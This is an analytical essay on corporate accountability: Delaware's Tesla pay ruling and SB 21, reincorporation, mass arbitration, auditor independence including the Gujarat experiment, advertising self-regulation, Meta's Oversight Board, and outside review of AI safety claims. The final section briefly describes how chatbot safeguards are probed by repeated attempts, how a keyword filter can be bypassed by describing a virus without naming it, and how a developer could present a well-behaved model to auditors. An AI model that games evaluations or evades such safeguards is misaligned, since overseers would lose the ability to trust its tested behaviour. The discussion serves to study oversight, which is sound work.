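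Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled for Tornetta in January 2024. She found that Musk had controlled the transaction, although he held 21.9% of the votes. She also found that nobody had really bargained with him over the size of the package and that the directors had misled shareholders before the vote. The defendants therefore had to prove that the deal was fair, and they failed. McCormick cancelled the whole package, worth about $56 billion.

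Within days of the judgment, Musk announced that Tesla would hold a vote on moving to Texas. On 13 June 2024 shareholders approved the move and, in a separate vote, the pay plan that the court had cancelled. Tornetta's lawyers feared that Tesla would use the move to escape the judgment, but Tesla assured the court that it would not affect existing liabilities or the law that applied to them. The move could therefore protect Tesla from Delaware's judges only in later disputes. Colombia's exit from the Pact of Bogotá similarly did not undo the boundary ruling it had already lost.

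Tesla's lawyers relied on the second pay vote instead. McCormick rejected that argument in December of that year, saying that no Delaware court had ever let a defendant overturn a judgment with a shareholder vote held after the trial.

### Delaware changes its law

By then other companies were leaving Delaware or threatening to, which put the state's revenue at risk. Taxes and fees from businesses registered there supplied 26.6% of its net revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). Legislators introduced a bill, SB 21, in February 2025, and Governor Matt Meyer signed it five weeks later.

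Before SB 21, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder escaped strict review only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough, except when the controller is buying out everyone else. A shareholder also needs at least a third of the votes to count as controlling, well above the 21.9% Musk held. Shareholders also lost some of their right to inspect company records, which they often need to build a case.

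SB 21 applies to past deals, but Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes an exception for suits already pending on 17 February 2025. Tornetta's suit was one of them, so Musk still needed to win his appeal.

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay plan. The justices differed on whether Musk and the directors had done wrong, and decided only that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy. A court can undo a transaction only if it can put both sides back where they started, and Musk could not get back six years of work. The Court awarded Tornetta $1 in damages and cut his lawyers' fee from $345 million to about $54.5 million, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*.

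The timing of this decision is consistent with a court giving way to departing companies, but the reasoning rests on established limits to this remedy, and one case cannot show which explanation is right. The legislature's motive is much clearer. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments* (2026) says that SB 21 followed a wave of announced departures. The same court unanimously upheld the law on 27 February 2026.

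### How many firms have left?

Between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million moved their incorporation out of Delaware and five moved in, according to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*. In 2022 and 2023, Delaware had gained four more such companies than it lost. The departures are still few, equal to about 0.9% of the 3,579 listed American companies above the same threshold, wherever they are incorporated.

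The evidence on new companies is mixed. Delaware's share of large stock-market debuts fell to 77% in 2025 and recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. By value, its share in that half-year was only 7%, almost entirely because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, chose Texas. Among businesses of every size, new incorporations in Delaware rose sharply in 2025, according to data from the law professor Andrew Verstein described in *More on “DExit”* (2026).

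Powerful shareholders drive many of the exits. In six of the twelve large departures in early 2026, one shareholder had more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes between them to approve Dell's move to Texas. A company without such a bloc can lose the vote, as Archer Aviation and Texas Capital Bancshares did in 2026.

Minority shareholders have also sued to block a move. When TripAdvisor's controlling shareholder approved a move from Delaware to Nevada, they argued that he would gain protection from lawsuits at their expense. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed in February 2024. A year later the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should normally defer to the directors on such a decision, which made it much safer for firms to leave Delaware.

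### What happened to share values?

Researchers have mostly used event studies, which compare how a share price moved around an announcement with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market.

*The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere. When SB 21 became public, the Delaware companies' share prices fell by about 1.4% relative to the others, a loss of roughly $700 billion. The fall was 2.3 percentage points larger at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. This supports the idea that investors disliked the bill's weaker protection for shareholders. But the news reached every Delaware company on the same day, so anything else that hurt founder-controlled companies at that time would have produced a similar pattern.

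In *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), two economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates report no discernible effect. They studied only S&P 500 companies, over the full five weeks between the bill's introduction and its signing. They acknowledge that their analysis was simple and lacked the usual controls. Other price movements over five weeks could easily hide a 1.4% drop, so this is weak evidence against Khoo and Tallarita.

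Both studies concern the change in Delaware's law. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) instead examined the moves themselves. Across 47 announcements, mostly of moves to Texas or Nevada, it found an average price change of −0.22%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its sample could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1% or more, while changes in corporate governance typically move prices by 0.2% to 0.5%. Many of the announcement dates were also still unverified. A large, uniform penalty for leaving looks unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

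### Is Texas more predictable?

Companies that leave Delaware usually say they want predictable law. Paul Grewal, the chief legal officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, complained of "unpredictable outcomes" there and did not want to depend on legislators to fix surprising rulings afterwards, according to Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations*. The complaint has some merit, since a 21.9% shareholder could not easily have known in 2018 that a court would treat him as a controller. Some companies also save money by leaving. TripAdvisor was paying Delaware about $250,000 a year and expected to pay Nevada $500, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit* (2025).

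Critics reply that the predictability these companies cite is often just a lower chance of losing. Since 2025 Texas has let companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% of the shares for shareholders who want to bring a derivative suit. Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares, and 3% of the company was worth about $17 billion on the day it moved. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) reports that a federal court has already applied such a rule, dismissing a suit by a holder of 100 shares in Southwest Airlines.

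Ann Lipton, a law professor, told The Texas Tribune that Delaware would struggle to match this rule because its lawyers depend on a steady supply of cases. She added that if more states copied Texas, shareholders might find it very hard to sue companies anywhere in the country.

Texas has also become less predictable. In November 2026 voters removed all three judges of the new appeals court that hears business cases. They also elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had voted against creating the business court. She may be able to replace the business court's judges from mid-2027 if the state senate does not confirm the current ones, according to Texas Public Radio's *‘They would have never done it’* (2026). Texas, with a far larger budget, also lacks Delaware's strong reason to keep companies content, which is that Delaware depends on the fees they pay.

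### Mass arbitration

SpaceX has incorporated in Texas and requires its shareholders to take securities claims to private arbitration instead of bringing class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint. Many American companies have long imposed similar terms on customers and workers. The US Supreme Court upheld such clauses for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018. Few people will pursue a claim for a few hundred dollars on their own, so the clauses have kept most small disputes from being heard.

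To help arbitration clauses survive in court, companies often promised to pay most of the fees. Law firms then took advantage of that promise by recruiting thousands of claimants, often online, and filing all their claims separately but at the same time.

In 2019, about 6,250 couriers filed arbitration claims against DoorDash, a food delivery company, saying it had wrongly classed them as independent contractors. The American Arbitration Association, which administered the claims, required DoorDash to pay $1,900 for each one, or nearly $12 million, before any arbitrator heard a case. DoorDash refused. In February 2020, in *Abernathy v. DoorDash*, Judge William Alsup ordered the company to arbitrate with 5,010 of the couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees. DoorDash had suggested a class settlement instead, and Alsup called this hypocrisy because the company's own contract denied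 couriers that kind of collective procedure.

DoorDash had already changed its contract in November 2019 to name a different arbitration provider. That provider's rules for mass claims put a few test cases first and delayed the rest, along with most of their fees.

More than 75,000 users of Amazon's Echo speakers filed arbitration claims alleging that the devices had recorded them without consent, and the fees ran to tens of millions of dollars. In May 2021 Amazon deleted the arbitration clause from its terms and sent customers to the courts of Washington state instead, accepting the risk of class actions that it had once tried to avoid. In July 2025 a federal judge in Seattle allowed a nationwide class action over Alexa recordings.

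Valve, which runs the video game store Steam, persuaded a court in 2021 to send customers with antitrust claims to arbitration. Lawyers then recruited tens of thousands of customers to file individually. Valve had promised to pay the fees on smaller claims. Some arbitrators also held the arbitration clause in Valve's terms unenforceable. Valve dropped the clause in September 2024, then asked a court to stop 624 arbitrations under way, arguing that the new terms applied to them too.

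Companies have had some success in resisting the fees. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to make Samsung pay about $4 million in fees for claims by some 35,000 customers. The American Arbitration Association has also replaced its initial charge for each claim in a mass filing with a flat fee, which weakens the claimants' leverage. But under California law, a company that pays its fees late risks losing the right to arbitrate, and courts may reject new terms they find unfair. Later in 2024 another appeals court struck down Ticketmaster's revised arbitration clause, partly because the results of a few test cases could bind customers who had no part in them.

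### How this differs from a reservation

A company that rewrites its arbitration clause acts much like a government that adds a reservation after being sued. Both keep the general arrangement but exclude the kind of case that hurt them. Opponents can also use these terms against the party that wrote them. France lost its case over Norwegian bonds because Norway could invoke France's reservation, and DoorDash had to pay for thousands of separate hearings because it had insisted on them.

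Filing early protects claimants less against a company than against a state. Under the *Nottebohm* rule, a government cannot remove a pending case from the ICJ by withdrawing its consent to the court's jurisdiction. After Tesla moved, however, a Delaware judge dismissed three derivative suits because the company's new bylaws required shareholders to sue in Texas, although the shareholders had filed before Tesla adopted the bylaws or completed the move.

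A company that changes where its disputes are heard still has to answer to some court. Tesla moved from Delaware's courts to those of Texas, and Amazon replaced arbitration with federal court. A government that leaves the International Court of Justice's optional clause may face no court at all. If a company ignores a judgment, a court can seize its property. A government can leave the clause by sending a letter to the UN, but Tesla needed its shareholders' votes to move, and Ticketmaster needed a court to accept that its new arbitration clause was fair.

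## What happens when the firm chooses and pays its reviewer?

A company can usually replace the auditor of its accounts, unlike a judge hearing its case, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. An outside evaluator working for an AI developer can face the same risk.

When a firm chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor can gain from giving a false report. In an invented example, an auditor makes a profit of 100 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. If it gives a bad opinion, there is a 40% chance that the client will dismiss it, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 500 = 200. If it gives a falsely clean opinion, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out. Fines and lost business would then come to 2,000, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. An auditor that cared only about money would therefore give the falsely clean opinion.

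A regulator could change that decision in two ways. It could bar the client from dismissing the auditor, who would then lose nothing by reporting honestly. It could also have inspectors re-check one audit in five. If they caught every false audit they re-checked, lying would cost the auditor an average of 0.2 × 2,000 = 400. The two measures support each other, because a client that cannot dismiss its auditor might bribe it instead, and re-checks raise the smallest bribe worth taking from 100 to 400.

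### Do companies shop for audit opinions?

An auditor who cannot fully endorse a company's accounts gives a "qualified" opinion. Chow and Rice (1982) studied a random sample of companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, and found that companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. But those that switched did not systematically move to audit firms that gave fewer qualified opinions, and limited evidence suggested that switching did not get them more clean opinions.

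In 2000 the accounting researcher Clive Lennox used a statistical model to estimate what audit opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. He concluded that companies successfully shopped for opinions.

Both findings can be true. Suppose 100 companies in deep trouble switch auditors, 100 healthier ones keep theirs, and 70 in each group then receive a qualified opinion. If the old auditors would have qualified the accounts of 90 of the troubled companies, switching spared 20 of them a qualified opinion, even though the two groups' rates are the same. Lennox's method can detect this effect, as well as cases where a company keeps a lenient auditor because a new one would be stricter.

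Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. These came significantly later in the reporting period than the others, as one would expect if companies waited to see how the audit was going.

The weakness of this approach is that one side of each comparison is a prediction. If a company's prospects improve in a way the model misses, the company may change auditors and also earn a better opinion, and the model will misclassify this as shopping. The same problem affects some figures in the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). Among financially distressed American companies, 57% shopped, either by switching auditors or by keeping the one they had. Auditors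 expressed serious doubt about the survival of 16% of the shoppers, compared with 28% of the rest. The 57% is less damning than it sounds, because a company that chose between two auditors at random would get the more lenient one about half the time.

Later work mostly supports Lennox but suggests that shopping depends on the market. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies got better opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm. According to *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, American companies also shop successfully for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where audit firms compete hard for clients, which fits the idea that an auditor with plenty of business can afford to lose a client.

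Some switches also have a more innocent explanation. The Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One* describes research on companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm and then received better opinions about their chances of survival. The researchers thought these companies mostly wanted a larger office with more relevant expertise.

American law now makes it awkward to dismiss an auditor. Under SEC rules, a listed company must announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any qualified or adverse opinion from the past two years and any serious disagreement over the accounts. It must also disclose certain consultations with the new auditor before the appointment, including any about what opinion that auditor might give. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's version of events, and the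 company must publish the letter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, to choose the auditor.

These rules help investors spot a suspicious dismissal, but they don't help if the auditor gives in to keep the client, because then the firm has no dismissal to announce.

### The Gujarat experiment

Financial audits are hard to study because researchers rarely know what the correct opinion would have been. They can check an audit of factory pollution, however, by measuring the pollution again. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in the Indian state of Gujarat with the state's pollution regulator.

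Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and take samples of air and waste water. The state could strike off auditors who cheated, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

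The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
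- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

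| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants in the new system than in the old one, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

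An independent survey about six months after the last audit visits found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

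A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for some of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, since those plants had bad records and their other samples were also far above average.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot be used to separate the effects of each part of the new system, because every plant in it got all the parts together. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee.

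There is weaker evidence about the separate effects of two parts of the new system, the bonus for accuracy and the re-checks. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as accuracy began to affect pay. Reports from the old system showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at once, so anything else that changed for them then could have caused the jump. Re-checks may also have helped on their own. When the colleges began visiting plants in the old system, auditors who had recently had a client re-checked there reported more accurately, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

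The results do make it unlikely that higher pay alone would have worked. An audit firm with clients in both systems had the extra money whichever plant it was visiting, yet it was more honest at plants in the new system.

Gujarat kept the reform and in 2015 began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network. TaxTMI reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also allocate auditors at random. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), the rules leave payment to future guidelines and do not mention the conflict of interest it can create. The rules do bar auditors who have other financial ties to the industries they audit. If plants pay their assigned auditors directly,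 India will have left out one part of the original reform, and nobody knows how much that part mattered.

### Advertisers who judge each other

The National Advertising Division, run by the non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews whether American advertisements are truthful. The industry supports the Division as an alternative to government regulation. Usually a competitor files a complaint and pays the filing fee, so the advertiser under review doesn't hire its reviewer and can't choose a different one.

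The National Advertising Division's decisions often go against advertisers. The case table in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 92 decisions on whether an advertiser had enough evidence for its claims. The Division fully accepted the claims in six and recommended changes to at least some claims in the other 86. This is partly because rivals have little reason to pay for a challenge they expect to lose. But the Division also opens cases itself, and in 2025 it recommended changes in all 24 of those that reached such a decision.

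Participation is voluntary, but BBB National Programs warns that if an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow the Division's recommendations, the Division will refer it to a regulator. The regulator is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take advertisers to court. In September 2025, for example, the Division referred a skincare company that had not given a substantive answer to questions about its sun cream (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Refers Primally Pure to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

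The Division closed 143 cases in 2025 and referred 12 of them, about 8%, to government. Another 20 were checks on whether an advertiser had carried out an earlier decision, and ended without a referral. Open refusal therefore seems fairly rare. But the remaining 92% of cases can't all be counted as compliance, because some closed without any recommendation, and a company can promise to change an advertisement and then quietly repeat the claim. The *NAD 2024 Annual Report* by Kilpatrick, a law firm that regularly appears before the Division, says that voluntary compliance was improving in 2024.

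The threat of referral to the FTC probably explains much of this. BBB National Programs says advertisers who at first refuse to take part often come back, and that those who reject its recommendations often eventually change their advertisements. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD to FTC What Next*, FTC lawyers say referred cases go "to the top of the pile", although the agency does not always take formal action.

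### AT&T sues the reviewer

A company can also fight back against the Division directly. In October 2025 the telephone company AT&T ran an advertisement calling its rival T-Mobile "the master at breaking promises". The advertisement drew on T-Mobile's poor record before the Division, which AT&T (2025) put at 16 or more adverse decisions in four years. Participants agree not to use the Division's decisions for promotion, and on 24 October BBB National Programs (2025) demanded that AT&T withdraw the campaign. Some television networks stopped showing the advertisement.

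AT&T sued within a week, asking a federal court to declare that the advertisement broke no rule. In December the Division's parent organisation withdrew its demand "in all respects" (The Desk, *BBB National Programs retracts challenge of AT&T ad spot*, 2025). It now accepted that AT&T had relied on public information about T-Mobile's marketing rather than on any particular decision. AT&T then dropped the case (Neenan, *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit*, 2025).

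T-Mobile accused AT&T of pressuring the Division into retracting a claim, according to The Desk's *T-Mobile accuses AT&T of bullying NAD into retracting claim* (2025). T-Mobile may be right, but AT&T's argument was at least plausible, and an organisation that has misread its own rules should correct itself. The dispute also concerned how AT&T could use the Division's work, so it is weak evidence of whether the Division softens its findings on advertisements.

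T-Mobile, which was resisting the Division's demands over one of its advertisements about AT&T, cited the lawsuit as a reason it could not meet them, according to PhoneArena's *AT&T just won a major advertising battle* (2025). The following month, the Division's appeal board found that T-Mobile had failed to follow its recommendations in a separate case, which Verizon had brought over claims about savings (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026)).

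### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its own reviewer, the Oversight Board. The board began work in 2020, and its members were academics, journalists and other public figures. Meta funds it through a trust, so it doesn't pay for each decision separately.

Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes the Board's two powers. The Board can take a user's appeal against Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and its ruling binds Meta. It can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta can decline them.

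Meta appears to obey the Oversight Board's binding rulings. Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years* cites a Board report on its first five years that says so, though this is the Board's own account of its success. The Board's recommendations matter far more than these rulings, which are easy to obey because each concerns a few posts among billions.

It is harder to tell how often Meta follows the Oversight Board's recommendations. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and puts 74% of them in a category that combines changes Meta has made, changes still in progress, and work Meta says it was already doing. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta has "implemented 75%", which is a much stronger claim but is probably based on the same broad category.

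Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says on Meta's behalf that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix by Meta gives the current status of 89 of them:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 24% |
| In progress | 49 | 55% |
| Long term | 17 | 19% |
| No further updates | 2 | 2% |

The 24% completion rate covers only the recommendations in the appendix, which are part of the 326 and may exclude many that Meta finished earlier. The appendix does show how much counting recommendations "in progress" can add to a headline figure. Among those about Meta's content policies, 34 of 43 were in progress and only six were complete.

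Some of the changes are real. For example, Meta began labelling content made or altered by AI, and it improved the notices it sends users when it restricts their posts after a government complaint.

### Meta changes its rules in 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He said that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". Meta replaced the fact-checkers with "community notes", which users write. Many people saw the changes as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

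None of this violated a binding ruling, because the Board's rulings apply Meta's policies to particular posts, and Meta can rewrite those policies. That April the Board sharply criticised Meta for acting "hastily", but Meta did not restore American fact-checking. Later in the year Meta sought the Board's advice on a narrower question, how to introduce community notes in other countries. Turner presents this request as evidence of the Board's influence, although Meta had already made the larger decision on its own.

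The Board's funding then came into doubt. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. By April 2026 it was considering whether to stop funding the Board, according to reporting cited by Social Media Today. In May it committed another $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. This adds to whatever the trust already held, so we can't work out the Board's yearly budget from it. The timing doesn't prove that Meta was punishing the Board for its criticism, since Meta's priorities had also changed in other ways.

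Meta has not silenced the Board, which issued a public statement in October 2026 on Meta's handling of elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement (Oversight Board 2026). Meta has also widened the Board's powers by letting it begin reviewing decisions to disable whole accounts.

### Honest findings and compliance

The reviewers in these cases gave unwelcome findings more readily when the company under review could not replace them or withhold payment over a particular finding. Gujarat's auditors became more honest when they were no longer free to please clients. An advertiser can't choose who hears a rival's complaint, and Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust instead of paying for each decision. The Gujarat evidence is by far the strongest, because it comes from a randomised experiment in which someone checked the reviewers' work. Nobody has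 checked the Oversight Board's decisions in the same way, and the Board may have held back when it feared for its funding, as some judges seem to have done under pressure from governments.

Compliance depended on whether someone with the power to impose a penalty would act on the finding. In Gujarat, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Honest audits led the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalized, to cut their pollution sharply. They had almost no effect on the rest, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

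The two voluntary bodies fit this pattern. Advertisers who ignore the National Advertising Division may have to deal with the FTC. No regulator backs the Oversight Board's recommendations, and when the Board objected to Meta's most important policy change since the Board was created, Meta went ahead anyway. Public criticism still has some effect, since Meta has adopted many smaller recommendations without any threat of a penalty, but most of them didn't require it to give up anything it badly wanted.

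## Who can review an AI developer's safety claims, and with what force?

A safety claim is a developer's statement that its AI system, safeguards or practices meet a stated level of safety. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that has learned a lot about dangerous viruses and claims that its safeguards stop users from getting expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Private contracts, political pledges and a few new laws determine whether an outsider can test this claim and what happens if it is false.

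### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer could ask the public chatbot for help with a weapon and see whether it refuses. This test needs no permission but proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards fail on one dangerous request in 1,000. A reviewer who sends 300 such requests has a 74% chance of seeing no failure (0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times). With 3,000 requests, that chance falls to 5%. Someone who wants a weapon can keep trying and learn from each refusal, so even a rare failure matters.

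The reviewer therefore needs time and a version of the model without its safeguards. If that version gives no useful help either, the claim is true however weak the safeguards are. If it does help, the claim depends on the safeguards, and the reviewer must also assess how well the developer protects the model from theft, because a thief could remove them.

Internal documents can show which tests the developer ran and whether it left out bad results. Staff interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as the fact that some business customers get a version with weaker safeguards.

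In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask for similar access to developers of the most capable, or "frontier", systems. They report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. Developers that grant more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can strongly influence the review's timing, scope and publication.

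Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A full account of how a reviewer got past the safeguards would help others do the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on the developer's premises.

### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can both report that a chatbot passed a safety audit, even if one spent a week with the public version and the other spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

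| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mostly assess a particular system | The best of existing practice; proposed as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
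| 3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at the first level might test the chatbot and take the developer's word that every customer gets the same safeguards. At the second level, the auditor would check the developer's records. The auditor would need to reach the fourth level to be sure that the developer had not prepared a specially well-behaved model for the test.

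A correct finding can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more auditing, but they also know from experience how little access developers give.

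### Evaluators who work by agreement

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, tests models by agreement with their developers. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do the same. In May 2026 the American government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release. These were renegotiated versions of agreements from Joe Biden's presidency, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

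The following month President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The shorter period leaves less time for the thousands of attempts that testing a claim about safeguards may require. The order also rules out using the testing to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. So if government testers got weapon instructions out of the chatbot, they could warn the developer, but the order would give them no power to stop the release.

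### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of checks:

- Controls that monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from biological weapons.
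- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting the companies. The accord now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire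 auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These dates are in an odd order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before settling the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The board committee may then meet before there is any audit report to read.

The accord leaves the most important questions to the companies. The National Law Review notes that the accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor, what qualifications auditors need or how they should test. It does not require companies to publish the results, and it names no agency to supervise the companies and no penalty for a breach. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies can apparently choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there.

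The accord also requires the auditor to assess only whether controls are "operating as intended", which differs from what the public wants to know. A filter designed to block requests that name certain viruses could work as intended while the chatbot helped anyone who described a virus without naming it. The auditor could then approve the filter even though the claim about weapons was false. A more thorough auditor might notice this, but would only have to tell the board committee, and the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about it.

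### California and New York

State laws go further because officials can sue over a breach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

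California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess the risks the framework covers. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law does not require any outside review, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used no outside evaluators.

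SB 53 also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This would cover the claim about biological weapons. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Legislators originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million but cut them in 2026 to bring them closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

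New York also requires developers to describe their use of third parties, but it doesn't require them to use any. Josephine Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that rigorous evaluators and "cursory tick-box consultants" would satisfy the law equally well. She adds that fining developers for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to promise little. A developer could break a promise to make 3,000 attempts to get past its safeguards, but probably not a promise of "appropriate testing."

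New York may get a reviewer that developers do not choose. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the governor has launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the Act's state enforcement office review developers' frameworks. Since the Act doesn't require outside assessment, the centre will presumably need developers' cooperation for any work that takes more than public access.

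### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first of these laws to require an audit, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, developers above the same $500 million threshold must hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public statements.

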